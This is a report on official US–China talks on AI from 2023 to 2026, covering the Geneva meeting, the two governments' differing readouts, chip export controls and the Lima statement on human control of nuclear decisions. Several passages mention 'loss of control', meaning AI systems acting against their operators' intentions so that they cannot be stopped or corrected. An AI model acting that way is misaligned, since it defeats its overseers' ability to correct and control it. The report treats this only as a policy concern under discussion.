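# US–China government talks on AI, 2024–2026: why they lapsed after Geneva and how they resumed

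## How the channel began, and who speaks for each side

The United States and China held their first official meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should discuss the subject. The second meeting took place in New York on 20 September 2026, 28 months later and under another US president. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, who had led the two countries' trade negotiations since 2025, discussed AI there during a round of trade talks. In this report, "the channel" means these official talks on AI, which have gone by several names.

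China's commerce ministry treats the New York meeting as the first session of a dialogue that He and Bessent set up under their trade consultations, according to *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. That is formally correct, since the dialogue has new chairs and a new institutional home. But the two governments had sent officials to discuss AI once before and then stopped, so New York counts as a restart for the question of why the talks lapsed.

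The channel matters beyond diplomacy because some proposals for making AI safe depend on the two governments reaching an agreement. In a treaty-first plan for advanced AI, the first necessary step is a binding international agreement, with the United States and China as the key parties. Such a plan can work only if the two governments can at least keep talking.

### Official talks, unofficial talks and readouts

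Diplomats call talks between serving officials Track 1. These officials speak under instructions and can present their government's position, hear the other side's, and commit their government if superiors approve. Such talks often end without commitments. The Geneva meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement, as China-US Focus reported in *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Track 2 talks are between scholars and former officials, who cannot commit their governments. Track 2 talks that serving officials join informally are usually called Track 1.5.

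Unofficial talks on AI began before the government channel and have been more frequent. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a paper from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, cites a count of eight Track 1.5 or Track 2 dialogues between 2022 and the spring of 2024. Only two dealt specifically with frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. By then, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run a series on AI in national security for more than five years. Its participants had been publishing a glossary of AI terms in instalments so that negotiators could later mean the same thing by a word such as "autonomous". Other expert meetings worked through case studies and simulated conflicts involving AI, according to China-US Focus.

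Camp and Bachman see two weaknesses in these Track 2 meetings. Most participants come from foreign policy or the military, with few from engineering or industry, and their conclusions don't bind any government. Camp and Bachman therefore recommend the meetings as preparation for official talks, or as a stopgap when official talks lapse.

As a stopgap, a professor with good contacts could pass on a message, but only an official could assure the other government that an incident was not a deliberate attack. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher whom The Straits Times quoted in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, imagined AI agents (programs that carry out tasks online by themselves) getting into sensitive infrastructure in the other country. He wrote that it is unclear how one government would then give the other that assurance.

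After a Track 1 meeting, each government usually publishes its own account, called a readout. Unlike minutes, a readout contains only what its drafters choose to include, and the other side does not sign it. It is good evidence of what a government wants on the record but much weaker evidence of what people said in the room, and an omission proves very little.

The US side initially gave more detail about the New York session than Chinese state media did. On 21 September, the Chinese state news agency Xinhua published four short paragraphs, which China Daily carried as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Only the last mentioned AI, in a single sentence: "They also held dialogues on AI-related issues." The same day, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a mechanism by which each country would notify the other of national security incidents,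 and that it wanted the two sides to settle on common goals and common threats, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. Eight days later, China's commerce ministry confirmed in a statement reported by Global Times that the two sides would set up a communication channel for AI incidents and meet again by the end of November.

The two governments' readouts differ even on the name of the talks. After Xi's visit to Washington later that week, the Chinese foreign ministry wrote of a "China-US AI Dialogue". The White House wrote "SI", for "super intelligence", the term President Donald Trump prefers, and added that the two leaders had agreed to use it, The Straits Times reported. Some claims appear in no readout. In November 2026 Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI,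 but VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks contained this. An oral account by one side can be true, but it can't be used to hold the other side to a commitment.

### The agencies on each side

Neither country has a single ministry in charge of AI, so each government's choice of delegates indicates what kind of issue it considers AI to be.

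Tarun Chhabra and Seth Center led the American delegation in Geneva, according to Watson (2024), *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI*. Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's staff that coordinates foreign and security policy across departments. Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Commerce Department also sent officials. It writes and enforces the export controls on chips, and it houses the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which in 2023 published the main American framework for managing AI risks, a voluntary one.

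The Treasury does not appear in Watson's list, but by September 2026 it led the US side, with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, working alongside Bessent. It took the lead because Bessent already ran the negotiations with He, and AI was added to their agenda. His remit has since grown well beyond a finance ministry's usual work. In a speech on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times article *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before their release.

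China sent officials from six bodies to Geneva. The Chinese readout, in the English translation by the website Geopolitechs, names Yang Tao as the Chinese chair. He headed the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, so a specialist in relations with America led the Chinese side, while technology officials led the American side. This difference may not mean much, since foreign ministries routinely chair talks of this kind.

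The other five bodies were these:

- The Ministry of Science and Technology had led the Chinese delegation to the AI Safety Summit in Britain in November 2023. Its expert committee had issued China's governance principles for AI in 2019.
- The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, writes most of the domestic rules on AI. It was also the main drafter of the Global AI Governance Initiative, the set of proposals that Xi announced in October 2023.
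- The National Development and Reform Commission is the state's economic planning body.
- The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the industries that build and use the technology.
- The office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the government. Its director, Wang Yi, sat in on the meeting between Xi and Biden in 2023.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, warned in the AI section of Huang, Kardon and Sheehan's *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (2023) that China's science ministry and cyberspace regulator had different abilities and worries. He added that China's leaders had sent mixed signals about which of the two would represent the country abroad. An American delegation would have to know which agency it was facing, because a question about how a laboratory tests a model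 for dangerous behaviour might mean a great deal to one and very little to the other.

China's commerce ministry, which now issues the Chinese statements on the AI dialogue, was not part of the Geneva delegation. It normally handles trade, including China's responses to US chip controls, so in 2026 it both reports on the talks about AI risk and threatens countermeasures over chips. In the United States, the Treasury leads the talks and the Commerce Department handles the controls. Chinese officials have noticed this division. After the United States tightened its chip rules in November 2026, Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese ministry, spoke of the "different practices" of different US agencies and of having some patience, as The Straits Times reported in *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

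### The chip controls and the Woodside agreement

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on the advanced chips that developers use to train and run large AI systems. Companies needed a government licence to sell China chips above a set level of performance or the most advanced machines for making chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, responded by offering Chinese customers modified chips that stayed just inside the limits. In October 2023 the Department changed the limits to cover those chips too, and extended the licence requirement to more countries so that Chinese buyers could not order through a third country. US officials described the approach as "small yard, high fence", meaning strict protection for a few technologies. China-US Focus reported that the Chinese government thought the controls covered far too much.

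The second set of US rules, which made it harder for China to build AI, came four weeks before Biden and Xi met. In the same few weeks, both governments publicly committed to international work on AI. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October, and Biden signed an executive order on safe and trustworthy AI at the end of that month. At the beginning of November, both countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, the British summit's statement on the risks of frontier AI. Camp and Bachman take China's signature as an early sign that it was willing to engage on AI safety.

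Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at the Filoli estate in Woodside, California, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) covers AI in one sentence, which says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve safety through talks between the governments. Biden also insists in the readout that the United States will keep preventing the use of its advanced technology against its own security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment".

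The Chinese account has more about AI but less about its dangers. *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, mentions AI in four places: twice in Xi's remarks on cooperation, once in a list of fields in which Biden is said to want to work with China, and once among the agreed results, next to a working group on narcotics. None of the four passages contains the words "risk" or "safety". Xi's sharpest remarks on technology are about the export controls, which he calls an attempt to contain China's development and asks the United States to lift. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported the agreement on talks separately in *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a two-sentence dispatch that also does not specify what the talks would cover.

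Sheehan attributed the difference to vagueness on the Chinese side, which is fair, though the vagueness is consistent. The American text treats AI as a hazard that two competitors should manage, while the Chinese text treats it as a field, like climate or agriculture, in which two large countries should work together. The two countries can discuss a hazard while every chip control stays in place, but if they are supposed to cooperate on AI, the controls are the first thing to discuss.

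Before Geneva, the White House announced that the two governments would discuss how they understood the risks of advanced AI systems and what they were doing about them. Nathaniel Fick, then the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, wanted the two sides to compare how they were aligning frontier systems with human values, that is, getting the systems to act as people intend. He thought the talks would let the countries find areas for joint work while they competed in others. US officials also hoped China would declare that humans, not AI, would control the use of nuclear weapons.

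Chinese officials wanted relief from the controls and proposed joint AI research and development projects, according to China-US Focus. They also wanted the United Nations to lead in making global rules, partly so that American companies and the US government would not write them alone. The Chinese readout of Geneva that Geopolitechs translated includes the complaint about American restrictions and the wish for a leading UN role. It does not mention joint projects, so the China-US Focus article is the only evidence for that proposal. American officials had little reason to accept joint projects or relax the controls. The controls existed to keep advanced technology away from the Chinese military, and joint development would have partly undone them.

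With aims so far apart, Sheehan thought the talks should start small. In the commentary by Huang and colleagues, he advised US officials to put mutual awareness and the exchange of best practices ahead of formal, binding agreements. He argued that each country's own regulations were the hard constraint on how its companies built models, and would matter more for safety than anything the two governments signed with each other. This approach makes the channel useful even without a treaty, but it depends on both countries having domestic rules worth comparing. The American rules rested largely on an executive order, which Trump revoked in 2025.

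Neither government had published a date, an agenda or a list of participants at Woodside. Officials needed six months to settle them.

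## The Geneva meeting of May 2024

The two delegations met at a hotel in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They talked for seven hours, with about nine officials on each side, according to The Japan Times (2024).

Middle-ranking officials led both delegations. Tarun Chhabra was a special assistant to the president and a senior director, Seth Center was an acting envoy without the rank of ambassador, and Yang Tao ran one department of the Chinese foreign ministry. Officials from other agencies accompanied them, but neither government listed anyone from defence.

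Axios' *U.S. kicks off AI safety talks with China* (2024) reported that American officials had expected the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning body, to lead the Chinese side jointly with the foreign ministry. The Chinese readout, however, named Yang as the only Chinese chair. Geopolitechs noted that the foreign ministry had given the job to its North America department rather than its arms control department. Karman Lucero, in Project Syndicate's *Managing the Sino-American AI Race*, concluded that for China's leaders the meeting was mainly about relations with the United States and only secondarily about governing AI. The ministry's choice between its two departments supports his conclusion better than the fact that a diplomat chaired the meeting.

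### The agenda

On the Friday before the meeting, American officials briefed reporters and tried to keep expectations low. They wanted to exchange views on the technical risks of AI and were not seeking a joint statement, according to Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024). They planned to discuss the risks of advanced systems, each government's domestic response to those risks, the American approach to AI safety principles, and the role of international governance. When reporters asked about nuclear weapons, an official said only that a first meeting would cover all the risks. Election interference was not on the agenda.

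The officials also told reporters that the United States was not proposing joint work on frontier research and that its "technology protection policies", which include the export controls, were "not up for negotiation". The American government had therefore publicly turned down both the joint research and the relief from controls that the Chinese delegation reportedly wanted, four days before the meeting.

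China's foreign ministry announced a wider agenda. The two sides had agreed to discuss the technological risks of AI, global governance and "other issues of respective concern", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. to hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024). The last item let the Chinese delegation raise chips. An American official had conceded this at the briefing, saying that the two sides would discuss each other's concerns on a range of AI issues. The Americans later complained that the Chinese had changed the subject, but chips fell under an agreed agenda item, though not the one the Americans had come to discuss.

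The timing also made the subject of restrictions hard to avoid. Earlier in May, Reuters had reported that the Biden administration was considering limits on Chinese access to the most advanced AI models, in addition to the limits on chips. Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) mentioned that report in covering the talks. The Chinese delegates would have gone into the meeting knowing that the controls might soon expand.

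### The two readouts

Each government published its own summary of the meeting on 15 May. National Security Council spokesperson Adrienne Watson issued the American one, and the Chinese one first appeared on the social media account of Yang Tao's department. Both are short, and they overlap less than one might expect for summaries of the same seven-hour meeting.

| Subject | US readout | Chinese readout |
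|---|---|---|
| Topic of the meeting | "AI risk and safety" | Risks of the technology, global governance, other concerns of each side |
| Safety | AI should be "safe, secure, and trustworthy"; the two sides compared their approaches to managing risk | AI should be "beneficial, safe, and fair"; both sides see opportunities and risks |
| Development | AI's benefits for sustainable development, in rich and poor countries alike | Steps each side is taking so that AI supports economic and social development |
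| Complaint against the other government | "misuse of AI, including by the PRC" | US "restrictions and pressure" on China in AI |
| Global rules | Continue building a global consensus; no mention of the United Nations | The United Nations as the main channel |
| The leaders' agreement at Woodside | A need for government experts to address the risks of advanced systems | An "important consensus" that both sides will keep implementing |
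| Further contact | Keep lines of communication open, as part of managing competition | Willingness to strengthen communication with other countries, including the United States |

Each government's readout includes its own complaint and omits the other side's. *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024), an Associated Press article, notes that Watson did not explain what "misuse" meant. The article mentions China's digital surveillance system, which relies partly on AI, and American lawmakers' worries about deepfakes. Geopolitechs guessed that the word referred to surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and thought the Biden administration had a domestic audience in mind in an election year. Watson may also have meant military use. Before the meeting, a US official had told reporters that China was deploying AI across its civilian and security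 sectors in ways that undermined American and allied security. If the delegation discussed a particular case, neither government has made it public.

The Chinese complaint is easier to identify, because Chinese officials had often protested about the chip controls. Geopolitechs translates it as a "stern stance" on "restrictions and pressure", while CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024), which the Chinese government carried on its English website, has a "solemn position" on "restrictions and repression". The Chinese word *daya* is closer to "suppression", so "pressure", in the version that American readers mostly saw, softens the protest a little.

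Translations also differ on the role of the United Nations. Geopolitechs gives it "a leading role", while CGTN keeps the more literal "main channel", meaning the place where governments go to make rules. The United States was then doing most of its AI diplomacy in the G7, a group of rich democracies that does not include China. It also worked through the UN, where in March 2024 the General Assembly had adopted, without a vote, a resolution on AI that the United States drafted and negotiated hard with China. But the Chinese government wanted the UN to be the primary forum, and the US readout leaves open whether it should be.

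Neither readout describes a single risk in any detail. Neither uses the phrase "loss of control", the usual term for the danger that an AI system will act against its operators' intentions and that they will be unable to stop or correct it. Both also omit nuclear weapons, a subject on which the two sides came close to agreeing. According to The Japan Times, the officials stressed a shared wish to prevent a nuclear war started by a computer.

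The two governments issued no joint statement, and neither readout gave a date for a second round. The Chinese ministry called the session the "first meeting" of an intergovernmental dialogue, which implied that another would follow. In the US readout, Watson referred only to a meeting and to open lines of communication.

### How American officials remembered it

Four people who attended the meeting described it to the Los Angeles Times two years later, as President Trump prepared to visit Beijing (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). They said that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes but was soon disappointed, because the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned the conversation to the export controls.

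The newspaper did not name the four or give their nationality, but the disappointment they describe is American. Parts of their account don't fit the 2024 record well. Officials had told reporters to expect no results, which doesn't suggest high hopes, although a government may well hope for more than it admits. A delegation of nine is also not especially large. Earlier evidence does support their main point, however. The Chinese government confirmed in its readout that its officials had raised the restrictions, and three months after the meeting Lucero wrote in Project Syndicate that China had resisted American efforts to separate AI risk from the controls. How much of the seven hours the subject took up is unknown.

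Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security advisor, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see "a trap" in any American proposal to limit a capability. By this reasoning, the leading country proposes limits to keep its lead, so a proposal that sounds more sensible will make its recipients look harder for a catch. Chhabra worked on Sullivan's staff, and Sullivan's remarks concern Chinese motives more than particular exchanges at the meeting.

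Chris McGuire, who led policy on China and AI at Biden's National Security Council, gave a harsher account in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. He wrote that the United States had sent leading technical experts to explain the greatest shared risks, and China had sent diplomats who complained about chips. He thinks the Chinese government regards dialogue on AI safety as a way to get the technology it needs to catch up. He also links its conduct to a long distrust of arms control, which Chinese military strategists have described as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages.

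Sullivan and McGuire agree about what happened but attribute different motives to the Chinese side. Sullivan thinks it feared a trap, which should have made it reluctant to meet again. McGuire thinks it hoped to extract technology, which should have made it want more meetings. He writes that the Chinese government had long sought such a dialogue, and the phrase "first meeting" in the title of the Chinese readout fits his view better. Both motives may have been present, in different officials or in the same ones.

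Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, spread the blame more evenly in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). The Americans brought technical experts to talk about extreme risks, Singer wrote, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted, so the two sides "expected to have different conversations". In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argued, based on Geneva, that each government should send senior officials and technical experts together.

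The contrast between American experts and Chinese diplomats is oversimplified, though. Four of the six Chinese bodies deal with science, economic planning, the internet and industry, and Lucero credited the meeting with including the agencies that govern AI in China. Published lists give the delegates' institutions but not who spoke or for how long. Yang Tao may have done most of the talking even though technical officials were present, in which case McGuire's description would be a fair impression of the meeting but would misstate who was in the delegation.

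### Chinese accounts

The Chinese commentary comes from scholars and think-tank researchers rather than delegates, and much of it appeared in state newspapers, which were unlikely to print criticism of the delegation. It still shows how the complaint about controls looked from the Chinese side.

Li Haidong, a professor at China Foreign Affairs University, told Global Times that Chinese representatives had raised the restrictions because they want AI to benefit everyone, while the United States tends to turn the technology into a weapon to keep its lead. On this view, the restrictions belonged in the talks because export controls determine who may have the most powerful hardware, which is a question of AI governance. An American official could reply that the controls are national security policy, which governments don't normally negotiate in talks on AI safety.

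Yang Mingjie, president of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, accepted more of the American premise. He said in Zhang (2024), *Beijing, Washington take steps to raise awareness on AI*, that China and the United States, as major AI countries, had a responsibility to study in advance how to counter the technology's risks. He also warned that leading nations were building "walls" with export controls, and that poorer countries might face "systematic crushing" when they tried to catch up. Su Xiaohui of the China Institute of International Studies told the same reporter that China wanted the UN involved so that some countries could not use AI to suppress others.

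Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences doubted that the Americans had come in good faith. He told Global Times that their briefing before the meeting suggested hardliners would not change their attitude, though China still hoped to cooperate.

Two weeks after the meeting, *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang, 2024), a paper by two Tsinghua University specialists on relations with the United States, compared what each country meant by risk. Its American list, taken from an official advisory committee, consists of misuse of AI, disruption of the economy and society, interference in democracy, and uncontrollable weapons. Its Chinese list consists of information warfare, leaks of national intelligence, leaks of companies' data, and false or harmful information. Apart from the weapons, nothing on either list resembles the runaway systems that the Americans say were at the centre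 of their agenda in Geneva. This omission fits what the four attendees said about how the subject was received.

A later essay by their colleague Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same Tsinghua centre, contradicts McGuire. In *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设*, which first appeared in English in Foreign Policy, Xiao (2026) wrote that the Chinese government has consistently asked for substantive technical engagement rather than "politicized discussions". Each side thus accuses the other of bringing politics into a technical matter. Xiao considers the main obstacles political, and she asks governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Judging by the Reuters report, the weeks before Geneva did not meet that standard. She also criticizes her own government for not publicly setting out a clear agenda for the talks that were due to restart in 2026.

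### Whether the danger was real or abstract

The American delegation's case depended on the claims that developers are making AI systems more capable, that such systems could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control, and that the harm would cross borders whichever country had built the system. If so, the two rivals share an interest in preventing it, even while they compete over everything else. A listener who rejects the claim about catastrophic harm has no reason to accept that conclusion, and will see the talks as a request to discuss limits on AI while American limits on chips stay in place.

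Many Chinese experts rejected it, or at least put it far in the future. They saw the risks as "rather abstract or distant", as Lucero wrote in Project Syndicate, while the controls were already hurting China's AI industry. Some thought the American approach was disingenuous, an attempt to lock China into second place.

Sullivan believes the scepticism was sincere. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials were less preoccupied than Americans with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can do any intellectual task a human can. They thought misalignment and loss of control had little relevance to how AI was spreading in China, where the state wanted it in factories and services. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told the newspaper that the Chinese see several races rather than one. Chinese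 policy in 2024 supports both accounts. Sun and Zhang cite a 2017 national plan that treated AI as a new engine for the economy, and an "AI Plus" initiative for industry in the government's 2024 work report. According to Lucero, the country's binding national rules on AI were mostly about controlling content.

Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and took part in the Geneva talks, does not believe that China was uninterested in AGI or unaware of its dangers. He told the Los Angeles Times that China had fallen behind because it lacked computing power, rather than by choice. Chinese engineers follow American work closely, he said, and leaders of the top Chinese laboratories had spoken openly about their shortage of chips, with some saying they might never catch up.

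Remler's evidence shows that Chinese laboratories would like to build the most advanced systems, so any claim by them to be indifferent is hard to believe. But it dates mainly from 2026 and is about engineers, so it is weak evidence of what Chinese officials thought at the time of the Geneva meeting. A foreign ministry official in 2024 could have regarded runaway AI as speculation even if every laboratory in China was trying to reach AGI. Many American engineers at the time were building such systems without worrying much about them.

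The Chinese delegation also had a reason to play down the danger, whatever its members believed. It had come to argue against restrictions on advanced chips, which would look prudent if AI could get out of control. The Americans had the opposite incentive. China also had an obvious reply, which the newspaper raises as a question: if only American companies are racing towards the dangerous threshold, who has the responsibility to stop?

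Still, Chinese officials did not dismiss catastrophic risk altogether. China had signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI six months earlier, and the Japan Times reported that both sides wanted to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer. Such a war would result from a government handing a machine a decision it should keep, which officials can prevent by an order to their own armed forces. Taking the risk of losing control over a frontier model seriously would have required them to accept a forecast about systems that did not yet exist.

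Sullivan told the Los Angeles Times he believed that Xi and Foreign Minister Wang Yi were convinced, "at a conceptual level", that AI required some cooperation, and that they authorised the talks for that reason. He said they felt considerably less urgency than the Americans and expected a longer process.

The disagreement has since narrowed. Singer points to the Shanghai AI Lab, whose own tests for extreme risks produced results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, called similar to his company's. Xiao recounts that Xi told a conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that AI must always remain under human control. By September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026), China's spy chief was warning that runaway AI could threaten the Communist Party's hold on power. These statements cannot show what Yang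 Tao's delegation thought in 2024, but they suggest that the scepticism in Geneva was open to change, which would be surprising if it had been only a bargaining position.

### Judgements at the time

Most analysts in the summer of 2024 judged the meeting by whether it had opened a channel, since neither government had promised anything else. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-American Studies in Washington told Xu and Yang (*Talks open window for cooperation*, 2024) that there had been a genuine sense of "constructiveness", because the two sides would need to coordinate on AI for a long time. Geopolitechs was blunter, seeing very limited consensus and no material outcome, but the two assessments are compatible.

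Manoj Harjani, a researcher at a Singapore institute, also valued the precedent. In RSIS's *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), he argued that governments cannot fully separate a dialogue on AI from the rest of their relations, and that the export controls would affect every later session. He thought the two sides should next discuss human control over nuclear weapons. The United States had made a commitment on this in 2022, and an American official had urged China that month to match it. He saw the question as increasingly pressing because China's arsenal had grown from 410 warheads to about 500 in a year, by one published estimate, although the United States had 3,708.

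On 6 June, Nathaniel Fick, the US cyberspace ambassador, said his government was interested in continuing the talks. In mid-June, China-US Focus expected them to continue with more senior officials and perhaps with defence departments, but it saw little chance of a formal AI treaty soon. It warned that parallel promises by the two governments would be hard to verify. It also questioned the value of a hotline for AI incidents, because earlier crisis hotlines between the two countries had worked badly.

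By August Lucero was more pessimistic about what officials could achieve. He wrote in Project Syndicate that Geneva had made it "painfully clear" that no grand bargain was near, and that both governments wanted other countries to see them talking. He recommended several narrow agreements instead of a single treaty, with unofficial experts doing much of the preparation. His example was fentanyl, where a deal between the leaders had led to law enforcement cooperation. He still assumed that the official dialogue would continue.

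Others were less sure of that. Harjani had warned in May that a Trump administration might suspend the talks. Sun and Zhang also worried about the American election, and proposed that the two governments set up regular sessions and start with small joint projects. They also suggested adding AI to existing dialogues on other subjects, so that talks on AI would not depend on a separate channel.

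## June 2024 to January 2025: no second round, and a statement on nuclear weapons

Jake Sullivan flew to Beijing at the end of August 2024, three and a half months after the Geneva meeting, on his first visit to China as national security advisor. He spent 14 hours in meetings with Foreign Minister Wang Yi, Xi, and General Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the commission that commands China's armed forces. They discussed many subjects, including fentanyl, Taiwan, and a second round of AI talks. The two governments then gave different accounts of what they had settled about the second round.

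### The promise of a second round

The Chinese account was firmer. *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, ended with a list of what the two sides had agreed to do. The last two items were a video call between regional military commanders and a second round of governmental talks on AI "at an appropriate time". A day later Yang Tao, who had chaired the Chinese delegation in Geneva, announced both at a press briefing. CGTN (2024) gave the timing in English as "in due course". Yang was the official most likely to lead the second round, but he gave no date for it.

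The American account contains no such agreement. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) lists AI as one of three Woodside commitments on which the two sides discussed "progress and next steps". It does include plans for the commanders' call in "the near future" and a call between the presidents in the coming weeks. The White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) again lists AI among the Woodside commitments.

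Sullivan went a little further at a press conference, saying they had discussed "work towards another round of AI safety and risk talks" (White House, *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan in Press Conference*, 2024). The Chinese government announced an agreement to meet, while Sullivan described a discussion about arranging a meeting. A Chinese reporter then asked what the administration hoped to achieve with China by January. Sullivan named a stable relationship, progress against illicit drugs and deeper contact between the two militaries. He said there were other issues too, but did not mention AI.

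None of these texts explains why the second round never took place. Probably too little time remained, and neither government wanted the meeting enough to hurry. Officials had needed six months to get from Woodside to Geneva. At that pace, a round they started planning in late August would have met in late February 2025, after Biden had left office. A second meeting should be easier to arrange than a first, so two governments that badly wanted one could have held it in the autumn. After Trump won the election on 5 November, an American delegation could have promised very little.

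The presidents' call planned during the same visit apparently never happened either. The White House readout of their November meeting gives a call on 2 April as their previous one. But the same readout lists "engagements between theater commanders", which Sullivan had said he would work for, among the military contacts that had resumed. The AI talks had no comparable sponsor, and neither government had announced a schedule for further sessions. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, which treats Geneva as a precedent for the later talks, warns that the two countries lack the "bureaucratic scaffolding" to develop agreements and carry them out.

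The chip controls made a second round less attractive to China, though there is no sign that they prevented it. In the Beijing talks Wang urged the United States to end its "suppression" of Chinese science and technology. Yang, at the briefing where he announced the AI round, listed China's right to development as one of four red lines. Sullivan reported a "vigorous give-and-take" over technology restrictions but no agreement. Singer recalls that a "chips for safety" bargain, in which the United States would ease the controls in return for Chinese commitments on AI safety, was rejected in 2024. Chinese officials therefore had little hope of getting at a second session what they had asked for at the first. Still, their own government announced the session, which suggests it was not refusing to attend.

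When Biden and Xi met in Lima in mid-November, neither government mentioned the promised second round in its account of the meeting. In the Chinese readout, Xi said the two countries had restarted or set up more than 20 communication mechanisms, and he named twelve fields with positive achievements. AI was not one of the twelve, although the ministry wrote elsewhere in the readout that the presidents had reviewed progress on it since Woodside.

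### The United Nations and Seoul

Both governments remained active on AI in larger forums. On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted, without a vote, a resolution that China had drafted on building AI capacity in developing countries. It called for help with skills, infrastructure and access to the technology, and for a fair, open and non-discriminatory business environment for AI. Chinese diplomats could cite that last passage against the chip controls, but the United States still co-sponsored the resolution, along with more than 100 other countries. China had co-sponsored the American resolution in March.

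Each government could endorse the other's resolution without changing any policy at home, because General Assembly resolutions do not bind governments and both texts covered only civilian uses of AI. The American resolution was mainly about making AI safe and trustworthy, and the Chinese one about sharing it more evenly. The Woodside readouts had differed in much the same way. The co-sponsorship gave both presidents something to cite in November.

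The two governments found it harder to agree on military AI. In September 2024 South Korea hosted in Seoul the second summit on the responsible use of AI by armed forces. About 60 countries, including the United States, endorsed its "Blueprint for Action", a non-binding set of principles. One was that humans should keep control of, and stay involved in, the actions that inform and carry out decisions on using nuclear weapons. China sent a delegation but did not endorse the document, although it had endorsed a vaguer text at the first summit, in The Hague, the year before. It had also stayed out of the American-led political declaration on military AI, which had 55 endorsers by Camp and Bachman's count.

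China may have stayed off the Seoul list because it objected to the forum, to the nuclear passage or to other parts of the blueprint, which covered military AI generally. Chinese diplomats often resist rules made outside the UN by groups in which the United States and its allies have the most influence. China's absence therefore does not show that its leaders wanted machines to launch missiles, and ten weeks later Xi accepted a shorter statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

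### The words agreed in Lima

Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November, eleven days after the American election, during the annual summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their last meeting while Biden was president. According to the White House, they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before.

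There are two Chinese texts. The first, the foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), is almost identical to the American readout on the nuclear point, except that the presidents "stressed" the need instead of affirming it. But it leaves out two American passages, one on the risks of AI systems and the need to make them safer, and one on caution in developing AI for military use.

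About three and a half hours later, the ministry posted a longer account by its spokesperson, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which contains both missing passages. The presidents see a need to "deal with risks of AI systems" and to take "a prudent and responsible attitude" towards military AI. The ministry gave no reason for issuing the fuller version, and drafters may simply have shortened the first one. The Chinese account of the Woodside meeting had not mentioned AI risk, so including it here was a small move towards the American wording.

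The official sentence does not mention AI, but its connection to AI is implied by the surrounding paragraph, which is about AI. Xinhua made the link explicit in *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), reporting that the leaders wanted "human control, instead of AI" over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### What the statement covers

The Lima statement covers only the leader's decision to launch nuclear weapons. It does not cover the work before that decision, when satellites and radars look for incoming missiles, analysts judge whether a signal is real, and planners prepare targets and options. It also does not cover how military units receive the order and carry it out.

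The gap matters most in early warning. If a machine-learning system reports an incoming attack and the leader has ten minutes to respond, a human still decides, but using information that the system has put together and nobody has time to check. An error by the system could start a war without anyone breaking the Lima commitment. The US Defense Department has reported that China is moving towards a posture in which it could launch a counterstrike on warning of an attack, before the missiles land. If that is right, accurate warning is becoming more important for China too.

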